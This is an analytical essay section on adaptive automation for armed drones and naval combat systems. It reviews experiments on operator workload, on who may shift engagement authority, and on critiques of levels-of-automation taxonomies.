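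In the first experiment, the software tracked performance on five types of task and raised or lowered the level of automation accordingly. Participants did better on the images and on other tasks than with a constant level. They preferred the adaptive version and felt it reduced their workload. But the software raised the level more often than it lowered it, because people performed better with more help and then rarely met the conditions for lowering it. If the constant level was lower than the level most people reached under the adaptive rule, they may have improved simply because they had more automation.

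Calhoun and Ruff's team then made it easier for the software to lower the automation level than to raise it. Participants spent more time at lower levels, where complacency is less likely, and were still faster and more accurate on the images than with constant automation. Extra automation is therefore less likely to explain the whole benefit.

Another possibility was that any change in the level of automation helps by keeping people alert. To test this, the team divided 24 people into two groups. The level changed in response to performance for one group, while for the other it changed at set times, as often as it had in an earlier adaptive experiment. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

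With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The level of automation also changed significantly more often in the performance group, so the groups differed in more than what triggered the changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a yoked design, in which each person in the comparison group receives the same changes at the same moments as a partner in the adaptive group, whose performance triggers them. Without such a test, the Air Force experiments support changing the level of automation but do not show that it has to follow the operator's performance.

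### Simulated weapon delivery

In a 2007 experiment, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the Air Force Research Laboratory had operators perform a simulated weapon-delivery task with uncrewed aircraft. A neural network estimated each operator's workload from physiological signals and switched on help when the workload was high. Operators performed better with this help than with randomly timed help or no help. They improved most when the workload threshold for switching on help was set for each operator rather than from the group's average.

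This is better evidence for the value of timing than the Air Force's comparison with the clock, although the trigger and the task were different. The help appears to have given operators more time instead of choosing targets for them, and an operator who completes more weapon deliveries in time has not necessarily made better decisions about what to hit. Wilson and Russell do not seem to have tested constant help. Such a test would matter to a designer because constant help needs no sensors.

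### Six aircraft and a "Fire" button

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) reports a South Korean experiment that combined reconnaissance with simulated strikes. Thirty volunteers, with an average age of 23, each supervised six automated aircraft. When an aircraft reached a mission area, the participant searched a photograph for a target, represented by a text box. On strike tasks, the participant clicked "Fire" if there was a target and "Abort" if there was none.

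The adaptive control station changed only the display. When an aircraft had five seconds or less left, it turned a time bar and part of the screen red, displayed the remaining time, and recommended which aircraft to deal with first. It based the recommendation partly on where the participant was looking and how long she usually needed. The participant still clicked "Fire" for every strike.

Lim and colleagues compared this station with a conventional one that lacked these features. They did not compare it with fixed or randomly timed versions of the same help. Only the recommendation used the operator's gaze. The colours and times responded to the mission, so a conventional display could include them without monitoring the operator. Participants rated the screen's colour change (1.27 points) much more helpful than the recommendation (0.40) on a scale where zero meant no effect.

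The average task took 2.93 seconds with the adaptive station and 3.20 with the conventional one. The success rate rose from 88.4 to 90.4 per cent. The paper gives two p-values for the difference in success rate, 0.002 and 0.064. The second is identical to the p-value for blinking and is probably a copying error. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because the paper describes the order of the stations as random but lists the conventional one first in its procedure.

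The average fan-out rose from 3.01 to 3.26, but everyone supervised six aircraft throughout. Lim and colleagues calculated fan-out by dividing the time available for the tasks by the time the operator needed. Since the time available stayed about the same, the 8 per cent rise in fan-out largely follows from the 8 per cent fall in completion time.

The published percentages also allow a calculation that is more relevant to weapons. Each participant had 170 tasks per station. If every completed but unsuccessful task was a wrong click, the averages were:

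| Outcome per 170 tasks | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150.3 | 153.6 |
| Wrong | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Not completed in time | 7.9 | 4.5 |

The adaptive station helped participants finish more tasks, but they made about as many wrong decisions as before. Lim and colleagues report reconnaissance and strike errors together, and do not separate firing at an empty scene from failing to fire at a target, so readers cannot tell whether wrongful attacks became more or less common.

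### A hundred vehicles at once

In field trials, one person has supervised far more than six vehicles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested swarms of small ground robots and drones at urban military training sites in its OFFSET programme. In a 2023 paper on the trials, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker conclude that one person broadly can.

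According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander selected a "play" for the swarm and could make small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football, rather than driving individual vehicles. If 100 vehicles carry out five plays in groups of 20, the commander supervises five plays. This helps reconcile the trials with laboratory estimates that one operator can supervise four or five aircraft.

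*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the same team's equipment. The team designed its system for up to 250 vehicles but had 183 for the final exercise, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air. More than 100 of these vehicles took part. Commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes, and in the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors. The sensors were useful because a rating every 10 minutes can miss a short period of overload.

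IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in a particularly challenging multi-day exercise. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the workload estimate crossed the overload threshold frequently, but for only a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. These accounts are compatible, since 3 per cent of a three-hour exercise would be about five minutes. If the swarm were armed, whether a request to attack arrived during those five minutes would matter a great deal.

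Another OFFSET team asked whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes that team's system, which was tested at five urban training ranges over four years. A separate team from the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific ran the field experiments, so "one operator" refers only to the person who gave the swarm its orders. Estimates of how much a swarm reduces staffing should include any support staff it would need on a real mission.

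The OFFSET results show that people can direct large swarms through high-level commands. The reported figures do not compare a swarm that adjusted its help to the commander with one that did not, so they do not show whether adaptive automation helps. They also cover workload and completed missions rather than the accuracy of decisions to fire.

### Sudden changes in 2026

A swarm can change size during a mission as vehicles fail or join, and an adaptive system might also take vehicles away from a busy operator. Hunt and colleagues studied how people react to such changes by showing 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload.

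When the number of drones fell by two between clips, workload tended to stay higher than when the number had not changed. When the number rose by two, workload was usually the same or lower. These differences disappeared with changes of eight or more, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh mentally.

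If the result also applies to real missions, taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may bring less immediate relief than we would expect from the smaller number of drones. But the effects were modest, and watching coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from supervising a mission. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most of the monitoring, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

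*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to help a person plan tasks for a group of robots. In its May 2026 volunteer study, operators were most stressed when something the mission needed was unavailable and they had to send robots to find an alternative. Their heart rate and skin conductance rose together then, but stayed fairly steady when the robots could start at once. Adaptive automation triggered only by the number of vehicles would not respond to this difference.

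Neither 2026 study tested help that switched on and off with the operator's workload, and neither appears to have involved decisions to fire. The evidence on adaptive automation for armed vehicles therefore still comes mainly from the older experiments.

### Decisions to use force

Some experiments with fixed levels of automation have measured attack decisions directly. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe one in which Dunlap tested operators with four, six and eight armed drones. The operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and they destroyed more objects that were not targets at higher levels of automation. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

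*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes another fixed-level experiment, by Rovira and colleagues. Participants identified the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to attack it. They did not supervise uncrewed vehicles. The software either listed facts about the possible pairings or recommended what to do, in the form of a ranked list, three options or a single choice. It was right 80 per cent of the time in some trials and 60 per cent in others.

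Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. When the software was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the list of facts. The drop was larger with the more reliable software, probably because people had more reason to trust it. An adaptive system that switched from facts to recommendations whenever an operator became overloaded would give her the advice that is hardest to ignore when she had the least time to check it.

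None of the adaptive experiments appears to report how often operators attacked something they should have spared. The results on workload and detection are encouraging, especially compared with manual work, but they don't show whether adaptive automation reduces these mistaken attacks. An operator with a lower workload might use the extra time to examine each target more carefully, or might become more inclined to trust the software.

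An overall rate of correct strike decisions can hide whether adaptive automation helps, because it counts missed targets and wrongful attacks as equal errors. Suppose two operators each receive 100 proposals, of which 50 are lawful targets and 50 are not. One operator approves 40 of the lawful targets and rejects all 50 of the others. The other approves all 50 lawful targets and 10 of the others. Both are right 90 times out of 100, but the first has let 10 lawful targets go and the second has carried out 10 wrongful attacks.

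## Should the operator or the system shift engagement authority?

Moving an armed aircraft from management by consent to management by exception gives the machine most of the engagement authority. Such a change can come about in four main ways:

| Arrangement | How the change happens | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The operator shifts authority | She picks a new level during the mission | The level stays the same |
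| People set conditions in advance | The system applies them during the mission | The level changes when a condition is met |
| The system proposes a shift | It sends the operator a message | A request lapses, but an announced change goes ahead |
| The system shifts authority by itself | Its own trigger starts the change | The level changes |

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* recommends a mixture of ways to start automation for the US Army's uncrewed vehicles. Operators would set some of the conditions for starting it before the mission. During the mission, the system could request permission to start the automation, or announce that it would start unless the operator overrode it. The article treats both the request and the announcement as leaving decision authority with the operator. Only certain responses that protect the crew could begin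 without permission.

An operator has much less authority over a weapon when the software announces a change in the level of automation than when it requests her approval. Suppose it announces a switch to management by exception while she is too busy to read the message. The switch goes ahead, and a countdown to an attack begins soon afterwards. She will probably miss the countdown too, so the weapon can fire without her agreeing to the switch or the attack.

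### Conditions set before the battle

Warships already use conditions set in advance, such as the doctrine commanders choose for the Aegis combat system. The "contracts" in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit applied a similar idea to a pilot's tasks. Setting conditions in advance leaves time to think and lets the crew rehearse what will happen.

A defence against fast missiles can, however, leave a person in control of the last step. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, had fairly high automation in 2007 for gathering information, analysing it and selecting an action, but low automation for carrying out the action.

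Whoever writes a condition for shifting authority has to foresee the situation in which it will apply. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski describe conditions that act as a safety net on a Dutch warship. The system steps in if, for example, the crew has not engaged a hostile missile before it reaches a certain distance, or has not identified an approaching aircraft by a set range. In such cases the operator may be distracted or putting off a decision with serious consequences, rather than overloaded.

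De Greef and Arciszewski note that designers can usually translate the time left to act into a distance from the ship. This works less well if threats differ greatly in speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover 15 kilometres, while one at 900 takes about 17. A rule that makes the defences automatic at 15 kilometres may do so too early for the slower missile and too late for the faster one. A rule based on the time left would avoid this problem if the ship could estimate the missile's speed accurately.

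### The case for the operator

The case for letting the operator shift engagement authority draws on how people delegate work. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that an operator should decide what to delegate to a machine, and in how much detail, much as a supervisor does with staff.

To delegate tasks, the operator needs to share with the machine a model that divides large tasks into smaller ones. Attacking an air-defence radar, for instance, includes finding it, identifying it, approving the attack and firing. The operator might delegate the whole search, or only the choice of route, and keep the approval for herself. To make delegation quick, Miller and Parasuraman borrow from a sports team's playbook, in which the name of a play stands for a set of actions that everyone already knows. They describe a prototype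 for planning uncrewed aircraft missions. In their account, a level of automation is a pattern of roles and authorisations for particular tasks.

An operator who has chosen the level of automation is more likely to know what it is. Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that users may be unable to predict the behaviour of an adaptive system. Unpredictable changes could reduce their situation awareness, although Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that several simulation studies found the opposite. The three researchers also expect some operators, especially those who value their manual skills, to resist a computer that dictates when they may use them. Operator control also makes it easier to assign responsibility, because a particular person decided to give the machine more authority.

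Choosing the level of automation adds to the operator's workload. Ruff and Calhoun describe FLEX-IT, an experimental Air Force interface meant to keep that extra work small. It let a drone operator move between flying with a stick and throttle and calling plays by voice. Nineteen drone operators reviewed storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments were encouraging.

An intermediate mode, nicknamed the "noodle", let the operator use the stick and throttle to bend a line on the map that showed where the aircraft would fly next. Setting a complex path typically took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun estimate that this would save about 90 per cent of the attention needed to fly the path by hand. Taking up to a minute is reasonable when planning a route, but a ship under missile attack may not have that long.

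### A direct comparison

In 2012 Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared adaptable with adaptive automation by having each participant supervise simulated drones under both. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the level of automation for analysing images whenever they liked. In the adaptive trials, the software changed it according to their performance.

Participants were slightly better at noticing changes on the screen when they controlled the level of automation themselves, but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Neither arrangement was clearly better overall. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may keep operators alert to unexpected events, while managing the level takes some time. They do not give the size of either effect. The experiment also varied the automation of image analysis, not of approval to fire.

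Participants' choices of level were closely related to their personalities. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, at which the software's answer stood unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted people chose a middle level that required their consent. These preferences do little harm in image analysis. If operators could choose engagement authority as freely, whether each attack needed a person's approval might depend on which operator was on shift.

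In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) aim to make delegation to machines as flexible as delegation between people. A commander would probably want to restrict that flexibility for weapons, as she already does when delegating authority to an aircrew.

An operator who chooses a level may still forget it. In experiments with fixed levels, Ruff and Calhoun found signs of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. They warn that fine adjustments to many tasks could cancel the benefit of lower workload. An operator who wrongly believes a weapon is waiting for her approval might ignore its countdown, whether she or the system changed the setting.

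### When the operator doesn't ask for help

Operator control works only if the operator notices that she needs help and has time to ask for it. De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of switching. They think it more practical for a colleague or supervisor to order the change, probably supported by independent workload measurements.

Toshiyuki Inagaki's models from 2000 use probabilities to determine whether a person or a machine should have authority in a critical event. One of them concerns a pilot's decisions during take-off. If something goes wrong on the runway, deciding whether to hand over control may take the pilot all the time available. A rule that always leaves the choice to the pilot can then lead to a worse outcome than one that sometimes lets the automation act.

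Another difficulty is that overloaded people may not feel overloaded, as an experiment with Dutch naval personnel suggests. Four warfare officers and four of their assistants worked at a simulated combat station for about 20 minutes at a time, identifying the aircraft and vessels around their ship and defending it against threats. Two scenarios involved conventional warfare, and two involved smuggling with the possibility of a terrorist attack.

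The smuggling scenarios contained a larger share of ambiguous contacts. In the runs without adaptive help, participants responded more slowly in these scenarios and left more contacts waiting for identification, but the workload ratings they gave every 80 seconds were no higher. One participant said his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time because he had not finished all his work. De Greef and Arciszewski infer that participants kept their effort comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting more risk.

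People who feel that their workload is bearable are unlikely to ask for relief, so this finding supports letting the system shift authority on its own initiative. But an officer who ignores a distant fishing boat to study a suspicious speedboat may be using good judgment, and software that counts unattended contacts would record this as a drop in performance. The warfare officers left more of the system's signals unanswered than their assistants did, probably because their training emphasises the difficult cases, so a threshold that suits the assistants might be wrong for the officers.

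### Separate authority for each track

The Dutch system avoids setting a single level for the whole ship. It divides the work by track, which is the system's record of one outside object, such as an aircraft or a boat. The operator and the software each form their own judgment of what an object is and whether it is dangerous, and the system stores the two separately. There are four levels of automation:

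- **Advice:** the operator can look up the software's judgment.
- **Consent:** the software points out where its judgment differs from hers.
- **Veto:** the software acts on its own judgment and tells her, so that she can intervene.
- **System:** the software takes over the task completely.

"Consent" has an unusual meaning here, because the software only flags a disagreement and does not request approval. The important change comes at the veto level, where the system starts acting on the software's judgment instead of the operator's.

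To relieve a busy operator, the system takes over some of her tracks. It should start with the work that contributes least to her situation awareness, such as identifying an airliner in its usual air lane. When her workload drops, the system gives the tracks back.

Working agreements limit what the system may take over. In *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft (2009) explain that the end user sets a lower and an upper bound on the automation in advance, so that the machine cannot take on responsibility the user did not intend it to have. For example, an agreement might allow any of the four levels for identifying airliners, but nothing above "consent" for engaging an aircraft with people on board. The software could then choose when to change the level, but only within those bounds.

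*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010) reports a trial of this approach with what appear to be the same eight naval officers. The adaptive system had an efficiency effect of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios. De Greef and Arciszewski report no negative side effects and say that participants' workload ratings and trust in the system were about the same with and without adaptive help.

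These results are encouraging for work such as identifying boats. But a trial with eight people can easily miss a rare and serious error, and an efficiency figure doesn't show how often participants would have attacked the wrong contact. The trial also took place in a simulator, and as of 2009 Arciszewski and colleagues had found no examples in the literature of adaptive automation in real operations.

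Separate authority for each track could also make mode errors more likely, because an operator with eight tracks might have to remember which four the system controls and what it may do with each. In *Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, experts thought that mixing levels of automation across the stages of a decision best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities. Their opinion is useful to designers, but it does not show that a busy crew could keep track of the mixture.

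### Eight tracks in forty seconds

Suppose a ship detects eight approaching tracks and the software proposes engaging all of them. The operator needs 12 seconds to judge each track but has only 40 seconds in total, so she can judge three, leaving five unreviewed.

Under management by consent, the ship does not fire at the five tracks the operator hasn't reviewed. If the system shifts to management by exception, the ship fires at all five, even though the shift gives her no more time to review them.

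Suppose six of the tracks are enemy missiles and two are friendly aircraft, and she reviews them in random order and always judges correctly. On average, the five unreviewed tracks include 5 × 6/8 = 3.75 missiles and 5 × 2/8 = 1.25 friendly aircraft.

| Rule for unreviewed tracks | Missiles the ship doesn't engage, on average | Friendly aircraft the ship attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 3.75 | 0 |
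| Exception | 0 | 1.25 |

The chance that she reviews both friendly aircraft is 6 in 56, or about 11 per cent. Under exception, the ship therefore attacks at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time. She could improve these odds by starting with the most ambiguous tracks, but she would have to know which those were.

Better analysis would help the operator without any shift in engagement authority. If the software displayed the evidence clearly enough that she needed only six seconds per track, she could judge six of the eight tracks. A commander would still have to decide in advance what should happen to the other two.

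The shift also takes time. If the operator spends five seconds choosing a new level or reading a message from the system, she has 35 seconds left, which is enough for two full reviews but not quite enough for a third. A condition she already knows from planning takes much less of her time, which is a practical advantage of setting conditions in advance.

Twelve seconds may be optimistic. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) report that one Dutch warfare officer took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge the system's signals about tracks. This time probably includes delays before he turned to the signal, so it does not measure how long he needed to judge a track. At that rate, he would still have answered only one signal in 40 seconds.

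The same figures show that a trigger based on performance can come late. De Greef and Arciszewski's model would have given the system more authority once this officer took longer than 35.9 seconds to respond. In the example, that leaves about four seconds before the deadline, too little time for the officer to judge another track after the shift.

A trigger based on the number of tracks could act sooner. In a separate experiment, de Greef and Arciszewski gave 18 students scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, and their workload ratings rose with the number of tracks. The scenarios with more tracks also had more hostile tracks, so the total number was not the only cause.

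### Weighing the two errors

Whether the ship should fire at tracks nobody has reviewed depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it does. Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed an expected-value model for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure. Their model weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and compares the totals for the person and the machine.

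A simplified version applies to the eight tracks. Let M be the harm from leaving a missile alone and W the harm from attacking a friendly aircraft. If the operator keeps the authority, the expected harm from the unreviewed tracks is 3.75M. If the system takes it, the expected harm is 1.25W. The shift reduces the expected harm if:

1.25W < 3.75M, or W < 3M

The ship should therefore shift only if attacking a friendly aircraft is less than three times as bad as leaving a missile alone. In general, it should fire on a single track if W/M is less than p/(1 − p), where W is the harm of attacking a friendly aircraft, M is the harm of leaving a missile alone, and p is the probability that the track is hostile. If 99 in 100 such tracks are hostile, the limit rises from 3 to 99.

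This calculation can justify automatic fire during a missile attack on a crewed ship, where M may be hundreds of deaths and nearly everything that flies straight at the ship at high speed is hostile. It gives little support for shifting authority when an aircraft is hunting a parked radar truck, because waiting usually does little harm and an attack on the wrong truck may kill civilians.

The result depends on the quality of its inputs. The probability has to come from similar situations, but an enemy may disguise missiles as airliners or send decoys. Someone must also put a value on the lives at risk. A commander can do this before a mission and defend the choice afterwards, whereas an operator with 40 seconds can hardly do it. The formula also counts only outcomes, so it gives no weight to having a person decide.

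### Who is responsible after the shift?

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo write that the human is always ultimately responsible for what a system does, and that people will always be responsible for overseeing lethal systems and overriding them in combat. They do not specify which human, and several people could be responsible after the system shifts engagement authority.

The operator could formally veto every attack, but she had time to judge only three tracks, so it would be unfair to blame her for the five she did not review. She would bear more responsibility if she had ordered the shift herself, although a decision made in two seconds under fire may not reflect much thought.

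The commander who allowed the system to make the shift is more plausibly responsible. She could foresee that it would happen when the operator was busiest, and she could have capped automation at a lower level. But this assumes that she understood the trigger. If the software learns a different threshold for each operator, as the Dutch model did from officers' response times, she may not know when authority will shift. The engineers who designed and tested the trigger then bear more of the responsibility. A signed working agreement would at least record who accepted which risk, though courts might still disagree about its legal effect.

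For a weapon that changes category, the American Directive 3000.09 relies mainly on senior review before the weapon enters service, while the Geneva characterization considers what the weapon can do. Neither approach determines who may change the weapon's mode during an engagement or whether the operator must acknowledge the change.

The directive requires controls to show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, so it counts against a shift in authority that she could easily miss. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, finds that people are more likely to keep trusting a system when it makes its changes visible and they can quickly override them. The operator can realistically override the system quickly if it has taken over identifying an airliner. If it has taken over approval to fire, she has only until the weapon launches to notice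 the change and reverse it, and for some weapons she can do nothing after that.

Working agreements can set a stricter rule. For an attack on a parked truck, the agreement could cap automation at management by consent, so that no trigger could start a countdown. For missiles approaching a ship, a commander could authorise management by exception in advance, for a stated area and period, and make sure the operator knows when it applies.

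## Why can a single level mislead a weapon designer?

A designer who relies on a working agreement to limit an armed aircraft to management by consent assumes that "consent" describes the operator's job well enough to protect her judgment. Several engineers and psychologists doubt that a level of automation can do this. Their criticisms are not fully independent, because David Woods of Ohio State University co-wrote two of the works below and the Pentagon's advisers cite his research in their report.

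### The Pentagon's advisers

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy in design. Its task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and concluded that they focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operator work together. The task force also thought the armed forces made too little use of proven automated functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

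A mission contains many functions, often running at the same time, and the operator and the machine may divide the work differently in each. Suppose an aircraft that hunts for radar trucks flies its own route, jams a radar unless the operator objects, and waits for her approval before attacking, while she points the camera by hand. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the flying is at level 7 or higher, the jamming at 6, the attack at 5 and the camera at 1. A designer could not tell from a single number for the whole aircraft which controls the operator needs.

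Giving each task its own level, as Britain's PACT contracts did, answers much of this complaint. But separate levels don't show how the tasks affect one another. If the aircraft turns to follow its route, its wing may block the camera just as the operator is checking the truck. The list of levels stays the same throughout, so it wouldn't reveal this conflict. A designer could find it by working out what the operator needs from the aircraft at that moment.

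The task force also criticised roadmaps that treat each level as a milestone. It said they led to brittle designs, which cope poorly with unexpected conditions, and that the armed forces then needed extra people to fill the gaps. Suppose a programme must move its aircraft from level 5 to level 6 by a certain year. Its engineers can reach the milestone by adding a countdown. They would have little reason to add the link missing in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which would pass cancelled orders to the firing software. That link could prevent some wrongful attacks but would not raise the level.

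The best reply to the task force is that it was criticising a misuse of levels. It acknowledged that people had misread Sheridan's taxonomy, which offered words for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment. Sheridan's book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* similarly says that the 1978 report was meant to counter the notion that a system is either automated or not, and was never meant to guide design. This defends the scale but not the roadmaps that others built on it. The evidence against the roadmaps is limited, though, because the task force reviewed programmes and studies but did not compare projects that used levels with similar ones that didn't.

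Bornstein (2015), in the Pentagon industry briefing *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, quoted the task force's definition of autonomy and its call for a different framework.

### Seven myths

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, welcomed the task force's criticism and extended it. They reject seven beliefs:

- Autonomy has only one dimension.
- Levels of autonomy give roadmaps a sound scientific basis.
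- Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
- "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous, whatever the task or situation.
- A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to work with people.
- A machine that takes over a task simply replaces or multiplies human effort.
- Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The belief that autonomy has a single dimension matters most for weapons. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A landmine is highly self-directed because nobody controls it once it is armed, but it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. A drone that identifies targets reliably but has to wait for approval is much more self-sufficient and much less self-directed. Which of the two is more autonomous depends on which property is counted. ALFUS grades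 and PACT contracts differ in the same way.

Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" for giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Holding back a capable machine can be under-reliance, as with NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers managed closely because a failure would have been so costly. The drone's commander, however, may require approval because she thinks a person should make the decision, even if she has no doubts about the software, so "under-reliance" is a doubtful description of that case.

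A machine with a good balance of ability and freedom can still be hard to work with if people cannot tell what it is doing or what it will do next. Woods calls such a machine "strong silent automation". A weapon at level 6 has to announce its attack, but the operator cannot tell from the message "attack in 20 seconds" why the software chose its target.

Bradshaw and colleagues also point out that the order of the levels isn't always clear, as with the middle levels of Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy. They argue that levels encourage designers to treat different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent, and to imagine tasks happening one after another when many happen together.

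Designers could remove the ambiguity by using one scale for ability and another for permission. ALFUS already has three axes, and Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly describes permission. But a score for ability would still depend on the setting. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which works well at home but would not work well outdoors in Antarctica. Likewise, a drone's score for recognising tanks would hold only for a stated kind of terrain, weather and traffic.

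### Two aircraft at level 5

Christopher Miller, who with Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate to machines by calling plays, objects to dividing automation into levels. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US Air Force's laboratory, he describes a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. Miller (2017) argues that any set of levels divides a continuous, multidimensional space into blocks, and that its users then treat everything within a block as alike.

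Miller's counterexample is an ordinary e-mail filter, which might delete obvious fraud without telling the user, move advertisements to a folder where she can recover them, and leave doubtful messages in her inbox. He argues that assigning such a system a single level, or a level for each stage of its components, misrepresents what it does and how people use it.

The same loss of detail affects approval of attacks. Two hypothetical aircraft are both at level 5, so neither attacks unless its operator approves:

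| | Aircraft A | Aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Time between proposals | 10 minutes | 40 seconds |
| What the operator sees | Live video and the reasons for the match | A still image and a score |
| Time before a proposal expires | 5 minutes | 15 seconds |

If an operator needs one minute to examine a target properly, examining aircraft A's targets takes 10 per cent of her time. Aircraft B's would take 150 per cent (60 / 40), and each proposal expires before she can finish examining the target, so she must either approve targets after a glance or let the proposals expire. A designer told only to build to "level 5" could deliver either aircraft.

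Systems at level 6, where the operator can veto an action before a countdown ends, can differ just as much. A ten-minute countdown gives the operator time to consult her commander, while a one-second countdown gives her almost no chance to intervene. As the countdown gets shorter, the veto becomes less usable, but the system stays at level 6.

Some differences between designs are discrete, though. If the operator faints, the level 5 aircraft holds its fire, while the level 6 aircraft attacks when its countdown ends, however long that takes. A designer needs to know which will happen, and a continuous measure of human involvement could obscure this. Miller's argument is therefore stronger against using a level as the whole specification than against recording whether a weapon needs approval.

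### The work that automation adds

Since the 1950s, engineers have drawn up lists of what people and machines each do better, known as MABA-MABA lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). *Modeling Human–System Interaction* lists people as better at judgment and inductive reasoning, and machines as better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. A designer might use this list to assign target approval to the operator and missile guidance to the computer.

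Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that this method treats automation as a substitute that can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They would ask how to make people and machines work well together instead of who does what.

A higher level of automation can give the operator more to do. Suppose she receives 12 proposals an hour and examines each for a minute. Under management by consent, this takes 12 minutes, and a proposal waits until she gets to it. Under management by exception with a 90-second countdown, she has to notice each countdown within 30 seconds to have a full minute to examine the proposal. If she checks the display every 30 seconds and each check takes three seconds, the 120 checks add six minutes an hour. Her work rises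 from 12 minutes to 18, and she saves time only if she examines the proposals less carefully. An audible alarm could remove the need for most of the checks without changing the level of automation.

Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce a table that contrasts the promises of automation with experience. The left and middle columns below paraphrase some of its entries, and the right column adds hypothetical examples from weapon control.

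| Promise | Experience | In weapon control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine takes work off people | It creates new mental work, often at the wrong time | A countdown starts while the operator is checking another target |
| People can concentrate on the right answer | They have more things to keep track of | She watches two proposals, a mode display and a chat window |
| People need less knowledge | They need new knowledge, and may lack the context to decide | She has to interpret a 90 per cent match without having followed the search |
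| People need the same feedback as before | They need new kinds of feedback | She needs to see which orders the software has received |
| People make fewer errors | New errors arise in coordination between people and machines | She accepts a cancellation that the software never receives |

Organisations may also use up the savings. Woods and Erik Hollnagel call this the law of stretched systems, under which people exploit any improvement to work faster or more intensively. For example, if software halves the time an operator needs for each image, her commander may give her twice as many aircraft.

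The US Navy once expected more capable machines to let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues call this expectation shortsighted, because a machine that performs its own task perfectly can still be hard to work with if it cannot coordinate with others. They give no figures on how the smaller crews performed.

The Patriot missile system is the critics' main example of a weapon. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) draws on a review by the Army Research Laboratory and uses Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to illustrate the consequences of myths about automation. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) argues that enthusiasts wrongly expect automation to reduce staffing, training and errors, although operators take on extra work such as monitoring the machine. Accidents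 can show that this extra work matters, but not how often it exceeds the work automation saves.

In the 2014 meta-analysis, operators on average reported a somewhat lower workload with more automation, so in the laboratory the added work does not usually cancel the benefit. Models based on levels can also account for side effects, as Parasuraman and colleagues' criteria for choosing a level do. Dekker and Woods's question leaves part of the designer's problem unsolved, because however well people and machines work together, someone still has to decide whether the operator or the aircraft releases the missile.

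### The exchange of 2018

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute. David Kaber, who created the ten-level taxonomy with Mica Endsley in 1999, wrote the opening article. EE World reports that he noted criticisms of the levels, including that designers should not use some of them and that they do not address the right design question.

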